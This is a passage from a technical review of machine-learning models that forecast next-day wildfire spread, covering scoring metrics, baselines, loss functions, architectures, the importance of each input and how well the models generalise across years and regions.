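The network scores higher than persistence on F1 but lower on accuracy. Its F1 advantage comes entirely from identifying more of the cells that burn, since its precision is slightly lower.

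Huot and colleagues report an AP of 28.4% for the network and 11.5% for persistence. The network's AP is about two and a half times as high, but its F1 is only about a fifth higher. Part of the difference comes from how AP is calculated. Persistence gives each cell a yes or no, so its precision-recall curve has only one useful point, whereas a model with graded probabilities has useful points along the whole curve, which can raise its AP. A fair comparison therefore includes both AP and F1.

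The baseline also shows how hard a test is. In WildfireSpreadTS, persistence averages an AP of 0.193 over the four years but reaches 0.287 on the 2021 fires. Gopakumar and Pannozzo's logistic regression, with just 361 parameters, reached 0.371 on the 2021 fires. That is higher than Huot and colleagues' 0.284, but only 1.3 times the persistence score for the same fires. All six models in Gopakumar and Pannozzo's study beat persistence on AP, but only three beat it on F1 at a threshold of 0.5.

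Persistence isn't useful when the label includes only newly burned ground, because it predicts no new fire. *Daily Wildfire Prediction with Spatial EDMD* (2026) scores only cells that have not yet burned, and notes that persistence gives every one of them a probability of zero. On DailyWildfireCAN, persistence has zero precision and recall and an AP of 0.003. A U-Net tested on fires from an unseen year has an AP of 0.285, which is 95 times as high, but that ratio is meaningless.

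Ettahri and colleagues therefore add a second baseline, which expands the burned area by one cell in every direction. This crude rule has an AP of 0.164 on the same fires. The U-Net's AP is 1.7 times as high, a smaller lead than it has over the first baseline and a much better estimate of what the model has learned. *FireGraphNet* applies the same idea by dividing each model's AP by that of the strongest simple baseline.

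Careless labelling can also give a model credit for predicting that a fire will stay where it is. In *FireSenseNet*, Han, Lee and colleagues (2026) rescored their model, counting today's fire as part of the answer and treating unknown cells as having no fire, as they had seen done in earlier work. The model's F1 rose from 0.418 to 0.603, and F1 for the other two models they rescored rose by 45% and 50%. F1 ignores true negatives, so relabelling the unknown cells could not have raised it. The gain must have come from rewarding the models for repeating the fire mask they were given as input.

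Without that shortcut, scores on the original dataset have risen slowly. On the 4,096-cell map, FireSenseNet's published precision and recall would mean 19 burning cells found, 22 missed and 31 false alarms. That is one more burning cell found and four fewer false alarms than with the 2021 network. Han and colleagues also chose the threshold on the test data, which inflates the result. They reported a 16% improvement in F1 over the older network, based on an F1 of 0.359 for that network. Its published precision and recall give 0.378, so the improvement is 11%. In September 2026, Esparza and colleagues combined three models and reached an F1 of 0.429 and an AP of 0.379, setting their thresholds without the test data.

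### How larger cells raise the score

Huot and colleagues also tested forecasts on coarser maps, where a large cell counts as burning if there is fire anywhere inside it.

| Cell width | Network AP | Persistence AP | Network AP divided by persistence AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 28.4% | 11.5% | 2.5 |
| 2 km | 39.8% | 19.5% | 2.0 |
| 4 km | 53.5% | 30.6% | 1.7 |
| 8 km | 66.3% | 41.3% | 1.6 |

The network's AP more than doubles between the first row and the last, but its lead over persistence shrinks. Much of the improvement comes from the task being easier on a coarse map, where fire fills a larger share of the area and a forecast that misplaces the fire by two or three kilometres can still mark the right cell.

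Merging cells into larger blocks can hide a forecast's errors, as the sixteen-cell map shows. At a threshold of 0.3, the forecast flags six cells, misses D2 and raises false alarms in B2 and C2. Suppose the cells are merged into four blocks 2 km wide, and a block is flagged if any cell in it was flagged. All four blocks are flagged and all four burn, so the forecast scores perfectly, but following it would mean evacuating the entire map. In the north-eastern block, the false alarm in C2 cancels out the miss in D2.

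An 8 km cell covers 64 square kilometres, enough to hold a town and several of the roads out of it, so the forecast cannot show which side of the town is in danger or which road will stay open. Huot and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the coarser predictions less useful in operations.

Some researchers keep the small cells but count a near miss as a hit. In *Does Your Wildfire Prediction Model Actually Work, or Just Score Well?*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) scored the same spread forecasts both ways. Their model's F1 was 37.7% when each cell had to match exactly and 81.0% when the scoring allowed small shifts in position. They argue that such shifts are acceptable for early warning but not for assessing damage after the fire.

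Allowing some distance error when scoring a predicted fire edge is reasonable if the tolerance suits the decision. On DailyWildfireCAN, raising the tolerance from 90 m to 270 m increases the best model's boundary F1 from 0.45 to 0.58. An error of 270 m would rarely change which evacuation zones need a warning, but an error of 5 km often would. The score is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper gives the tolerance in metres.

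### What a cell-by-cell score leaves out

None of the standard measures records how far a missed cell is from the flagged area. At a threshold of 0.5 on the sixteen-cell map, the forecast misses C3, which is right next to the flagged area, and D2, which is two kilometres from it. Each counts as one false negative. But the family in D2 has less reason to expect the fire than the family in C3, who may see it coming or hear that the next street has orders to leave.

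Distance measures can fill this gap. *Random Forest-Informed Cellular Automaton for Large-Scale Wildfire Spread Modelling* (2026) reports the Hausdorff distance between the predicted and observed perimeters, which is the largest distance from any point on either perimeter to the nearest point on the other. In this example it is 2 km, measured between cell centres, entirely because of D2. Because a single stray detection can determine the result, the paper also gives the average distance between the two fire fronts.

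A pixel score also mixes new spread with continued burning. The sixteen-cell forecast finds three of the five burning cells, a recall of 60%. Two of the three it finds, A2 and A3, were already on fire, and everyone there should have left. The forecast finds only one of the three cells that the fire newly reaches, B3, so its recall for new spread is 33%. On the 4,096-cell map, if the network finds all 11 cells that keep burning, it finds only 7 of the 30 new ones. *Short-term forecasting of wildfire spread* (2026), which models a California fire from 2018, reports that its scores for burning cells depend partly on this mix and calls for separate scores for newly burning cells.

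Even among new cells, those at the fire's edge are the easiest to predict. Ettahri and colleagues divided the ground outside the existing burn into bands and scored each separately. Their best model's F1 falls from 0.53 within 90 m of the burn to 0.17 beyond 360 m. People 360 m from a fire may already be under an evacuation order. The forecast is weakest farther out, where an early warning would give people the most extra time.

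Pooling cells from many fires also hides failures on small fires. Suppose a test set has one fire of 400 burning cells and ten fires of 4 cells each. A model that finds all of the large fire and none of the small ones has a recall of 91% despite missing ten of the eleven fires. Huot and colleagues report that their network can miss small fires entirely, and give the Evans Canyon Fire in Washington State in September 2020 as an example. Scoring each fire separately and averaging the results would expose these failures.

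Finally, the standard scores take no account of who lives in a cell. One simple alternative would be to count residents instead of cells:

$$\text{resident-weighted recall} = \frac{\text{residents of burning cells that were flagged}}{\text{residents of all burning cells}}.$$

If a forecast finds 40 of 41 burning cells but misses the one containing the only village on the map, its recall is 98%, but its recall weighted by residents is zero. The weighted measure also has a gap, because it depends on population records, which show where people live and can leave out people staying at a campsite.

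## How the models turn inputs into a fire map

Next-day spread models differ in how much of the map and how many past days they use to calculate each cell's probability of fire. The simplest use only the cell and its immediate neighbours, while the most elaborate use the whole map for the past five days. Elaborate models usually score higher, but some of the largest gains have come from changes in training, not new types of model.

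### One cell and its neighbours

Huot and colleagues trained two simple models to compare with their neural network. For each cell, both take 108 numbers as input, which are the values of the twelve input layers at that cell and its eight neighbours.

Logistic regression multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the sum to a probability:

$$z = b + \sum_{k=1}^{108} w_k x_k, \qquad \hat{p} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

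Because this model only adds the contributions together, it can learn that adjacent fire and strong wind each raise the risk, but not that wind matters more when it blows from the burning side.

A random forest can learn such combinations. It averages the predictions of many decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions such as "Is the cell to the west burning?" and then "Is the wind above 30 km/h?" The trees in this forest could be up to 15 questions deep.

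The random forest reached an AP of 22.5%, compared with 19.8% for logistic regression and 11.5% for persistence. It detected more of the burning cells than logistic regression did (47% versus 35%), but a smaller share of the cells it flagged were burning (26% versus 33%).

To predict fire in a cell, both models use data only from that cell and the cells next to it. The spot fire on the sixteen-cell map started in D2, and none of the surrounding cells was burning the day before, so neither model's inputs would have shown a fire nearby.

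### The whole square

A convolutional network applies the same kind of weighted sum to small blocks of cells, usually 3 by 3. Each set of weights is called a filter, and the network applies it at every position on the map to make a new map. One filter might produce high values along the eastern edge of a fire, and another where the vegetation is dry. Further filters combine these maps, and each round widens the area that can influence a cell's value.

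The U-Net, a convolutional network that researchers first used on medical images, combines this wide view with precise positions. Han and colleagues built a small network of this type as a baseline. It processes one sample from Next Day Wildfire Spread as follows:

1. The sample enters as 12 layers of 64 by 64 cells. Two rounds of filters turn them into 32 new maps of the same size.
2. The network shrinks each map by keeping only the largest value in every block of 2 by 2. It then applies more filters, which produce 64 maps of 32 by 32.
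3. It repeats this step twice more, ending with 256 maps of 8 by 8. Each position now represents a square 8 km wide and draws on an area tens of kilometres across. These maps can show that a large fire lies to the west, but not exactly where its edge is.
4. The second half of the network enlarges the maps in three steps, back to 64 by 64. At each size, a "skip connection" adds the maps that the first half made at that size, which restores the lost detail.
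5. A last filter reduces everything to one number per cell, and the formula for $\hat{p}$ above converts it to a probability.

For a house 2 km east of the fire, the model can therefore get the fire's size and position from the small maps and the vegetation in the house's cell from the skip connections.

Huot and colleagues' 2021 network also shrinks and enlarges its maps, but it has no skip connections. It reached an AP of 28.4%, nearly six points above the random forest. It predicted fires that were rounder and smoother than the real ones, and it sometimes merged fires that were close together. Han and colleagues' baseline, which has skip connections and some other differences, reached 33.5% on the same dataset.

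Their main model, FireSenseNet, handles fuel and weather separately. One branch processes the fire mask, elevation, vegetation and population, and the other processes the eight layers for weather and dryness. At three map sizes, the model calculates a number α between 0 and 1 for each position and uses it to balance the two branches:

$$F_{\text{fused}} = [\,\alpha \odot F_{\text{fuel}}\,;\ (1-\alpha) \odot F_{\text{weather}}\,].$$

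Here *F* stands for a branch's maps, ⊙ means multiplying position by position, and the semicolon means stacking the results. Removing the balancing step while keeping both branches lowered F1 from 0.418 to about 0.39.

The advantage is smaller on AP, where FireSenseNet scored 0.344 and the plain baseline 0.335. Separate branches did not always help. Ettahri and colleagues tested a network with separate branches for weather, fire history and landscape on DailyWildfireCAN. It had the lowest AP of their five multi-day models, and its results varied widely between training runs.

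Transformers, the type of network behind large language models, can compare distant parts of the map directly. In Han and colleagues' tests, a transformer with 11.3 million parameters (learned weights) had an AP of 0.270, well below the 0.335 of the baseline, which has 1.2 million parameters. A much smaller transformer did about as badly, so excess size probably doesn't explain the low score. The researchers attribute it to the transformer having to learn from about 15,000 examples that nearby cells matter most, whereas a convolutional network is designed to favor them from the start.

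Ettahri and colleagues also found that transformers scored lower than the U-Net, with APs of 0.185 and 0.205 against 0.285. OlmoEarth and DINOv3, two large models pretrained on other images, did not score higher than the U-Net either. But transformers can work well on this task. The best single model that Esparza and colleagues tested on Next Day Wildfire Spread uses a transformer for its first half, and with three added components it reached an AP of 0.367, higher than FireSenseNet's.

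### How training counters the shortage of fire

During training, a network adjusts its weights to reduce its *loss*, a number that measures how wrong its predictions are. The standard choice is cross-entropy. For a cell with label *y* (1 if it burns, 0 if not) and predicted probability *p*, it is

$$L_{\text{CE}} = -\big[\,y \log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\,\big].$$

This loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match how often cells burn. But so few cells burn that a network can achieve quite a small loss by predicting a very low probability everywhere. Researchers commonly put more emphasis on fire in three ways.

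**Weighted cross-entropy** multiplies the loss on burning cells by a number *w*:

$$L_{\text{WCE}} = -\big[\,w\,y \log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\,\big].$$

Huot and colleagues used *w* = 3, which penalizes a missed fire three times as heavily as an equally confident false alarm. They tried a range of weights and chose the model with the best AP, so the 3 is not an estimate of how much worse a missed fire is for a household. The weight also makes the predicted probabilities higher than the true frequencies.

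**Focal loss** reduces the contribution of cells that the model already predicts well. If $p_t$ is the probability that the model gave to the correct answer, then

$$L_{\text{focal}} = -\alpha_t\,(1-p_t)^{\gamma}\log p_t.$$

Here $\alpha_t$ is a class weight like *w*, and γ is usually 2. An unburned cell with a 1% predicted chance of fire has $p_t = 0.99$, so focal loss multiplies its cross-entropy by 0.0001. For a burning cell with a 10% predicted chance, the multiplier is 0.81. Correcting a missed fire therefore reduces the loss much more than becoming more certain about unburned land far from the fire.

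**Dice and Jaccard losses** reward overlap between the predicted and actual fire. They are versions of F1 and IoU that use probabilities instead of yes-or-no predictions:

$$L_{\text{Dice}} = 1 - \frac{2\sum p\,y}{\sum p + \sum y}, \qquad L_{\text{Jaccard}} = 1 - \frac{\sum p\,y}{\sum p + \sum y - \sum p\,y}.$$

If the loss is calculated separately for each map, missing a fire of 4 cells increases the loss as much as missing one of 400. That could help with small fires, which tend to count for little in cell-by-cell losses.

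Suppose a network gives each of the 41 burning cells on a 4,096-cell map a probability of 10%, and each of the other 4,055 cells 1%. The total loss divides up like this:

| Loss | From unburned cells | From burning cells | Share from burning cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 40.8 | 94.4 | 70% |
| Weighted, *w* = 3 | 40.8 | 283.2 | 87% |
| Focal, γ = 2, no class weight | 0.004 | 76.5 | over 99.9% |

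With ordinary cross-entropy, nearly a third of the loss comes from cells the network already predicts well. Focal loss removes almost all of that contribution. The Dice loss for the same map is 0.90 out of a maximum of 1, because the predicted fire barely overlaps the real one.

The choice of loss made a large difference on WildfireSpreadTS. Lahrichi and colleagues started from the dataset's best single-day model, a U-Net whose first half is a standard image network called ResNet-18. It had an AP of 0.341. They kept the architecture and changed the training, which raised the AP to 0.468 on fires from years that the model had not trained on. They then removed their changes one after another from a version that used only fire and vegetation data:

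| Version | AP |
|---|---|
| All changes | 0.455 |
| Without pretraining on ordinary photographs | 0.456 |
| Also without focal loss | 0.345 |
| Also without using AP to choose the final model | 0.321 |

Removing focal loss reduced AP by about 24%, while pretraining made no difference. Choosing the final model by F1 when the test uses AP caused a smaller drop (last row).

Larger networks did not help. Replacing the U-Net's ResNet-18 with a ResNet-50 more than doubled the number of parameters and gave an AP of 0.459. A transformer version of similar size reached 0.437. In *U-Net with Hadamard Transform and DCT Latent Spaces*, Luo, Rong and colleagues (2026) tested a much smaller network, with 370,000 parameters. It reached an F1 of 0.591 on WildfireSpreadTS, about the same as the 0.589 of a U-Net with 14 million. A network that small could run on modest hardware near a fire. Their higher F1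 of 0.702 on Next Day Wildfire Spread is not comparable with other results, because they included today's fire in the area the model had to predict.

### Several past days

A single fire mask shows where the fire is but not which way it has been moving. Masks from several days show both, and an earlier mask may fill a gap where cloud hid part of the fire.

One type of model, a ConvLSTM, processes the daily inputs in order and keeps a grid of values as its memory. For each new day, learned "gates" set how much of the old memory to keep and how much new information to add.

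UTAE, a U-Net with temporal attention, processes the days separately and then combines them. Researchers developed it to map crops from satellite images. With five days of WildfireSpreadTS data on a map of 128 by 128 cells, or 48 km on each side, it works like this:

1. The first half of a U-Net processes each day separately, using the same weights every time. This produces five sets of maps, the smallest 16 by 16.
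2. The model adds a code to each set to mark its place in the sequence, from the oldest day to the latest.
3. At each position on the 16 by 16 grid, it calculates five weights that add up to 1. They might be 0.05, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, with the most weight on the latest day.
4. It uses the weights to merge the five days into one:

$$\bar{z}_{ij} = \sum_{t=1}^{5} a_{t,ij}\, z_{t,ij},$$

where $z_{t,ij}$ is the information from day *t* at position (*i*, *j*) and $a_{t,ij}$ is that day's weight.

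5. It enlarges the grid of weights and merges the bigger maps in the same way. The second half of the U-Net then turns the merged maps into probabilities.

The weights can differ across the map. If smoke covered the northern flank on the latest day, the model could give more weight to the previous day in that area only.

The original UTAE labeled each image with its day of the year, which matters for crops. Lahrichi and colleagues instead labeled each image with its position in the five-day sequence, which raised the AP from 0.419 to 0.452. With a ResNet-18 as its first half, UTAE reached 0.478, their best result. That is 0.010 above their best single-day model, a small gain given that results vary by about 0.09 between test runs, mostly because some years are harder to predict than others.

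Data from past days helped more on other datasets. *From Next Day Wildfire to Next Days Wildfire* reports an average precision (AP) on AFSeq of 0.242 for a single-day U-Net, 0.302 for a ConvLSTM and 0.321 for the ResNet-18 version of UTAE. On DailyWildfireCAN, three days of data raised the AP from 0.285 with a U-Net to 0.340 with a ConvLSTM and 0.352 with UTAE.

In the DailyWildfireCAN comparison, the single-day and multi-day results are not strictly comparable because they come from different test sets. The multi-day models need three days of history, so Ettahri and colleagues left out samples without it, which reduced the test set from 16,052 samples to 13,242. The same requirement prevents these models from making a forecast in the first two days of a fire, when officials may have to make their first evacuation decisions.

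Which model performs best can also depend on the metric. In Gopakumar and Pannozzo's comparison of six models, a U-Net trained with cross-entropy had the highest AP, but a ConvLSTM and a ResNet-18 U-Net had the highest F1, IoU and precision. At a threshold of 0.5, the U-Net with the best AP predicted fire over an area four to five times as large as the one that burned.

*From Next Day Wildfire to Next Days Wildfire* extends UTAE to forecast five days in a row. The extended model, UTAE-AR, merges data from the past days as UTAE does and uses the result as the starting memory of a ConvLSTM. It predicts tomorrow's mask, then uses that prediction as an input for the day after, and so on. Training only on correct masks would not prepare the model for inputs that contain its own errors, so the researchers replace some of them with the model's predictions, up to half by the end of training.

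UTAE-AR reached a next-day AP of 0.382 on AFSeq, 19% above the best earlier model, with about a fifth of the parameters. Predicting more days does not by itself explain the gain, because training the ResNet-18 UTAE to produce all five days at once lowered its next-day AP from 0.321 to 0.229. The advantage also depends on the data. On the original WildfireSpreadTS test, UTAE-AR only matched Lahrichi and colleagues' best AP of 0.478.

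### Fire as a network of neighbours

*FireGraphNet* treats the landscape as a graph, a set of points joined by links, whereas the earlier models treat it as an image. It forecasts 12 hours ahead instead of a day. The points are hexagonal cells about 0.9 km apart. Two one-way links join each pair of neighbours, because fire may pass easily in one direction and not in the other.

Each link has five numbers: its compass bearing, how closely the wind blows in its direction, the change in elevation, whether similar fuel continues across it, and whether a barrier such as water blocks the way. The wind value is +1 for a link pointing straight downwind and −1 for one pointing into the wind.

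The model updates each cell using its neighbours, a process called message passing. In the version that the researchers prefer, the update is

$$h_i' = \phi\Big(h_i + \sum_{j \in N(i)} \text{ReLU}(h_j + W e_{ji})\Big),$$

where $h_i$ describes cell *i*, $N(i)$ is its set of neighbours and $e_{ji}$ holds the five numbers for the link from *j* to *i*. *W* and φ are learned, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. A burning neighbour can therefore count for more when the wind blows from it towards cell *i*.

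The researchers scored only unburned cells within five rings of the fire's edge, or about 4.5 km. On five California fires, the model had an average precision of 0.071, compared with 0.037 for a rule that ranks cells by distance from the fire. A model with the same information about each cell but no message passing reached only 0.039. These scores look low compared with those on other datasets because models get no credit for predicting that burning cells will keep burning, and only 1.65% of the scored cells burned.

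When the researchers trained a U-Net on the same cells, its AP was 0.077, and the difference from the graph model could be due to chance. The graph model's probabilities were closer to the observed frequencies, though. When they trained the U-Net to predict all the ground burned by the end of the period, including what had already burned, its AP for new growth fell to 0.023, worse than the distance rule. As with focal loss, the training objective affected the results more than the architecture did.

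### Which inputs matter

Huot and colleagues tested each input by removing it and training the network again:

| Input removed | AP |
|---|---|
| None | 28.4% |
| Today's fire mask | 6.8% |
| Humidity | 26.1% |
| Maximum temperature | 26.8% |
| Wind speed | 27.2% |
| Vegetation | 27.7% |
| Wind direction | 28.3% |
| Elevation | 28.8% |

Removing today's fire mask cuts the network's AP by three quarters, far more than removing any other input. Repeated runs differ by about half a point, so the 1.2-point loss from removing wind speed is probably real but small, and the loss from removing wind direction could be due to chance.

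With only the fire mask as input, the network reaches an AP of 22.9%, slightly more than the random forest achieved with all twelve layers. Adding the vegetation layer raises this to 28.2%, almost as high as with all the layers. This is partly because the inputs are correlated, so a network that loses one weather layer can get similar information from another.

Han and colleagues instead tested their trained network by replacing one input at a time with its average value, without retraining it. Replacing the fire mask reduced F1 by 0.21, and replacing the energy release component reduced it by 0.019. Replacing wind speed increased F1 by 0.001.

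Lahrichi and colleagues' best AP on WildfireSpreadTS, 0.478, came from a model with seven inputs: the fire mask, the hour of detection, two vegetation indices and three bands of satellite imagery. It received no wind, temperature, humidity or terrain data. Adding weather, terrain and land cover gave 0.477, and adding weather forecasts as well gave 0.475.

### Why wind adds so little

Wind is one of the main forces that drive a fire, so these results probably reflect the data and the tests rather than how fires behave.

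Han and colleagues blame the daily averaging of the wind data, and the coarse weather grid may also play a part. A test on DailyWildfireCAN is consistent with this. Ettahri and colleagues ran a cellular automaton, a simple simulation in which fire spreads from cell to cell according to wind, slope and vegetation. It had an AP of 0.165, against 0.164 for expanding the fire by one cell in every direction. The automaton was designed to use wind but gained almost nothing from wind data on a 9 km grid, although poorly tuned rules could also explain the result.

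Most of these models also receive the current day's wind rather than the next day's. Adding the weather forecasts in WildfireSpreadTS did not improve the score, but their grid is so coarse that finer forecasts might still help.

Huot and colleagues supply wind direction in degrees, which puts 1° and 359° at opposite ends of the scale even though they are almost the same direction. They also flip and rotate training maps at random to add variety. The recorded wind direction must then be adjusted to match, but they do not report doing this. Without that correction, the training maps would show fires running every way relative to the recorded wind, and the network would learn to ignore wind direction.

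The scores themselves can also hide the value of wind. Many of tomorrow's burning cells are in or next to today's fire, and a model can find those without wind data. *FireGraphNet* tested this by hiding the weather and wind inputs and scoring each distance from the fire separately:

| Cells scored | Change in AP without weather and wind |
|---|---|
| All together | +0.015 |
| Ring 1, next to the fire | +0.012 |
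| Ring 2 | −0.009 |
| Ring 3 | −0.028 |
| Ring 4 | −0.045 |
| Ring 5 | −0.043 |

Without weather data, the model scored lower on 10 of the 11 fires in the experiment and was worse at predicting fire three to five cells away, although it appeared to do better on the combined score.

This is the strongest evidence on the question, because the effect appeared or disappeared within the same experiment depending on the scoring method. Better weather data, from a 3 km grid, may have contributed. The test probably still understates the importance of wind, because the weather data were about eight and a half hours old when each 12-hour forecast period began. The model also excludes everything beyond the fifth ring, where 37% of the new burning in California's 2018 Woolsey Fire took place.

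Weather also matters more for predictions further ahead. UTAE-AR's AP for the third day was 0.236 when it received weather forecasts for the coming days, and 0.154 when it received today's weather repeated for each day.

Esparza and colleagues tried to build the effect of wind into the network. A transformer calculates how strongly each part of the map should influence every other part. They added a term to this calculation that favours the downwind direction. The network learns how much weight to give the term and can reverse its effect. The term closely followed the recorded wind, as its design ensures, but it matched the direction of fire spread much less closely, and it cannot correct for wind data that don't reflect conditions at the fire.

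The model also looks up three past fires in similar conditions and uses them to adjust its forecast. The adjustment improved the score just as much when the researchers substituted random fires, so an official might be wrong to treat the similar fires as the reason for the prediction.

### When the wind turns

If the west wind on the sixteen-cell map shifted overnight to blow from the north, the fire would run south into the bottom row. The model gave A4 a probability of 10% and B4 20%, so a threshold of 30% flags neither cell. A family in B4 would go to bed with the fire apparently heading past them and no warning from the map.

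Most of these next-day models have no input that would reveal the change. An analyst could try to test for it by editing the wind layer and rerunning the model. But if the model barely responds to wind, the new map would look almost the same, and the analyst might wrongly conclude that the southern side was safe.

When forecasters expect the wind to turn, officials need an estimate that accounts for the new wind, such as one from a physics-based simulator, before they decide which side of the fire to warn. The machine-learning map is more useful when conditions change little from one day to the next.

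## Performance in new years, new regions and extreme fires

Agencies run spread models on fires that start after the models were trained. A test score is a good guide to performance on those fires only if the test fires were just as new to the model, which depends on how the researchers divided their data between training and testing.

### Splitting the data

If researchers randomly assign each day's sample from a twenty-day fire to training or testing, day 10 might go to the test set and day 11 to the training set. The correct output for the day 10 sample is the day 11 fire mask, which the model already received as an input during training. A network that memorises part of its training data can therefore score higher on this test than it would on a new fire.

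Keeping each fire entirely on one side of the split removes this leak, but fires from the same summer still share a drought, a run of weather and sometimes a valley. In the published version of the WSTS+ paper, *Improved Wildfire Spread Prediction with Time-Series Data and the WSTS+ Benchmark* (2026), a ResNet-18 U-Net using all the inputs had an AP of 0.460 with whole years held out and 0.542 with whole fires assigned at random. The AP of two transformer models also rose, by between 0.06 and 0.09, but the U-Net stayed ahead of both. A random split would therefore have led to the same choice of model but overestimated how well it would perform in a new year.

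Nearby fires can cause a similar problem. To avoid this, Ettahri and colleagues hold out two regions of Canada and drop any training fire within 50 km of them. AFSeq splits its data by fire because the mix of countries varies greatly between some years, so holding out a year would also change the geography. Its main scores therefore measure performance on new fires from regions and years that are also in the training data.

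### Four more years of fires

Lahrichi and colleagues built WSTS+ because they expected more training data to help larger networks. They divided its eight years into four pairs, trained each model on two pairs and tested it on a third pair. This doubled the training data from two years to four.

The same three models that had reached an AP of 0.45 to 0.48 on the original dataset reached about 0.35 on WSTS+, and the larger network still had no advantage. The average fell because 2016, 2017 and 2022 were much harder to predict, both for models trained on WSTS+ and for models trained on the original data. The extra training data had not made the models worse, since a U-Net scored about the same on the original years, 2018 to 2021, with or without it.

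Results also vary widely within the original four years. *From Next Day Wildfire to Next Days Wildfire* gives scores for UTAE-AR on each test year, with three runs that used different combinations of the other years for training and validation:

| Test year | Persistence AP | UTAE-AR AP, lowest to highest run |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 0.192 | 0.485–0.511 |
| 2019 | 0.112 | 0.356–0.374 |
| 2020 | 0.193 | 0.475–0.497 |
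| 2021 | 0.276 | 0.561–0.579 |

The score varied by up to 0.2 depending on the test year, but by less than 0.03 depending on the training years. An agency cannot know whether the coming season will resemble 2019 or 2021, so the range of scores across test years is more useful to it than the average.

### Why some years are harder

Lahrichi and colleagues offer three possible explanations. If *x* stands for a model's inputs and *y* for tomorrow's fire, the data for a year follow

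$$P(x, y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x).$$

The first explanation is label noise. The satellites may have missed more fire in some years, making the recorded *y* wrong more often. The second is a shift in the inputs, $P(x)$, for example because more fires burned in grass. The third is a change in fire behaviour, $P(y \mid x)$, meaning that the same weather and vegetation led to different spread. This could happen if crews were stretched across many fires, since the inputs don't include firefighting.

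The inputs changed between years. *Improved Wildfire Spread Prediction with Time-Series Data and the WSTS+ Benchmark* reports that grassland made up 56% of the land cover in 2016 and 50% in 2022, but only 24% in 2021. Forecasts of no rain were also much more common from 2021 onwards, although the share of days without rain hardly changed, which suggests that the forecast data changed rather than the weather. Unusual inputs do not necessarily make a year hard to predict, since 2021 had the largest share of no-rain forecasts and was still the easiest year.

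The amount of fire probably matters too, because AP tends to be lower when fewer cells burn. More than 60% of the images from 2017 and 2022 contain no active fire, compared with about 35% in 2021.

UTAE-AR also tends to score worst in years when fires move enough that today's fire map is a poor guide to tomorrow's, which is when officials most need a forecast. Across the four test pairs of WSTS+, its AP had a correlation of 0.98 with that of the persistence baseline, which predicts that fires will stay where they are. Four pairs are a small sample, but the table above shows much the same pattern.

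Three experiments could help separate the explanations:

- To test for label noise, researchers could rescore the same forecasts against perimeters mapped from aircraft. If the hard years then scored as well as the easy ones, the satellite labels were at fault.
- To test for shifted inputs, they could compare samples from 2017 and 2021 with similar land cover, weather and fire size. If the gap disappeared, the difference in inputs would explain it.
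- If the gap remained, they could train one model on half of the 2017 fires and another on an equal number of similar fires from other years, then test both on the rest of 2017. A clear win for the first model would suggest that fire behaved differently that year.

If neither model did well, the inputs may lack the information needed to predict that year's fires. More years of data could help if the inputs have shifted from those in the training years, but would do little about fire that satellites keep missing.

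### New regions of Canada

Ettahri and colleagues run three tests. The first uses 2024 fires in regions the model knows. The second uses fires from 2017 to 2023 in two regions it has never seen, one in the west and one in the east. The third uses 2024 fires in those two regions. The table gives the AP for each:

| | New season | New regions | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fires in the test | 304 | 383 | 56 |
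| Expanding the burned area by one cell | 0.164 | 0.127 | 0.144 |
| U-Net, burned-area map only | 0.162 | 0.122 | 0.160 |
| U-Net, all inputs | 0.285 | 0.218 | 0.175 |
| UTAE, three days of inputs | 0.352 | 0.306 | 0.259 |

The U-Net's AP drops from 0.285 to 0.218 in the new regions, probably just because the fires there were harder to predict. The one-cell rule isn't trained on data from any region, yet its AP falls by a similar proportion, and the U-Net scores 1.7 times as high as the rule in both tests.

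When the season is new as well, the U-Net's lead shrinks to 1.2 times, apparently because most of what it learned from inputs other than the burned-area map is no longer useful. Adding weather, vegetation, terrain and satellite images to that map raised the AP by 0.123 in familiar regions, but by only 0.015 when both region and season were new (third row). Forest data did particularly badly. A U-Net given only the burned-area map and forest-structure data had an AP of 0.243 in familiar regions but 0.123 in the hardest test, less than with the burned-area map alone. It may have learned local links between forest type and spread that do not hold elsewhere.

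UTAE kept more of its advantage, perhaps because a fire's recent movement is a similar guide to its spread in any region. But at a threshold of 0.5, it missed 60% of newly burning cells in the first test and 70% in the third. Officials in a new region who relied on the 60% figure would underestimate how much fire the map misses.

The third test has only 56 fires, and the two held-out regions may not be typical. In a separate experiment, the researchers held out each of Canada's ten regions in turn and tested a model built on DINOv3, one of the two networks pretrained on other images. Its AP averaged 0.304 (standard deviation 0.072 between regions), compared with 0.194 on the two regions in the main test. Scores also differ by province. The U-Net's AP was 0.192 in Alberta and 0.357 in Manitoba.

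There is only weak evidence that pretraining helps most in unfamiliar places, even though pretrained networks have learned from images of many landscapes. In new regions, OlmoEarth had an AP of 0.221 and DINOv3 had 0.194. When the season was also new, they had 0.183 and 0.189. A U-Net that also received the age of the satellite image did slightly better than either, with 0.233 and 0.192. The researchers kept the pretrained weights fixed and used them only to process the satellite images, so adapting the weights to fire data might give better results. Even then, an image that may be weeks old cannot show today's wind or the fire's latest position.

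### Moving between continents

AFSeq can be used to test whether a model trained on US fires works abroad. Using seven inputs that both datasets share, UTAE-AR had an AP of 0.354 on AFSeq when trained on AFSeq, and 0.238 when trained on WSTS+. The loss was smaller on WSTS+, where AP fell from 0.429 when trained on WSTS+ to 0.343 when trained on AFSeq. Some of the loss may come from the difference in cell size, because AFSeq's cells are smaller and a fire of the same size covers more of them.

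A model trained on both datasets did nearly as well on each as a model trained on that dataset alone, with APs of 0.346 and 0.416. The ResNet-18 version of UTAE improved on WSTS+, from the 0.354 published by Lahrichi and colleagues to 0.406, though other differences in training may explain part of the gain. If the gain holds up, adding fires from other countries improved the model's predictions, whereas adding more years of US fires had not.

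The AFSeq team also trained UTAE-AR on two of its three regions and tested it on the third:

| Region left out | AP with the region in training | AP without it |
|---|---|---|
| South America | 0.364 | 0.206 |
| Southern Europe | 0.279 | 0.243 |
| United States | 0.343 | 0.305 |

The figures in *From Next Day Wildfire to Next Days Wildfire* show a small drop in performance for southern Europe, within the variation between test splits, although the paper describes it as no decrease. The drop for South America is much larger. South America supplies 453 of the 1,194 fires, so leaving it out also removes over a third of the data. The region includes Bolivian forest, flat Argentine savanna and steep Chilean terrain, a mix that the other two regions may not represent well. A fire agency in Bolivia could not assume that a model tested in California and Spain would work there.

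### Large and small fires

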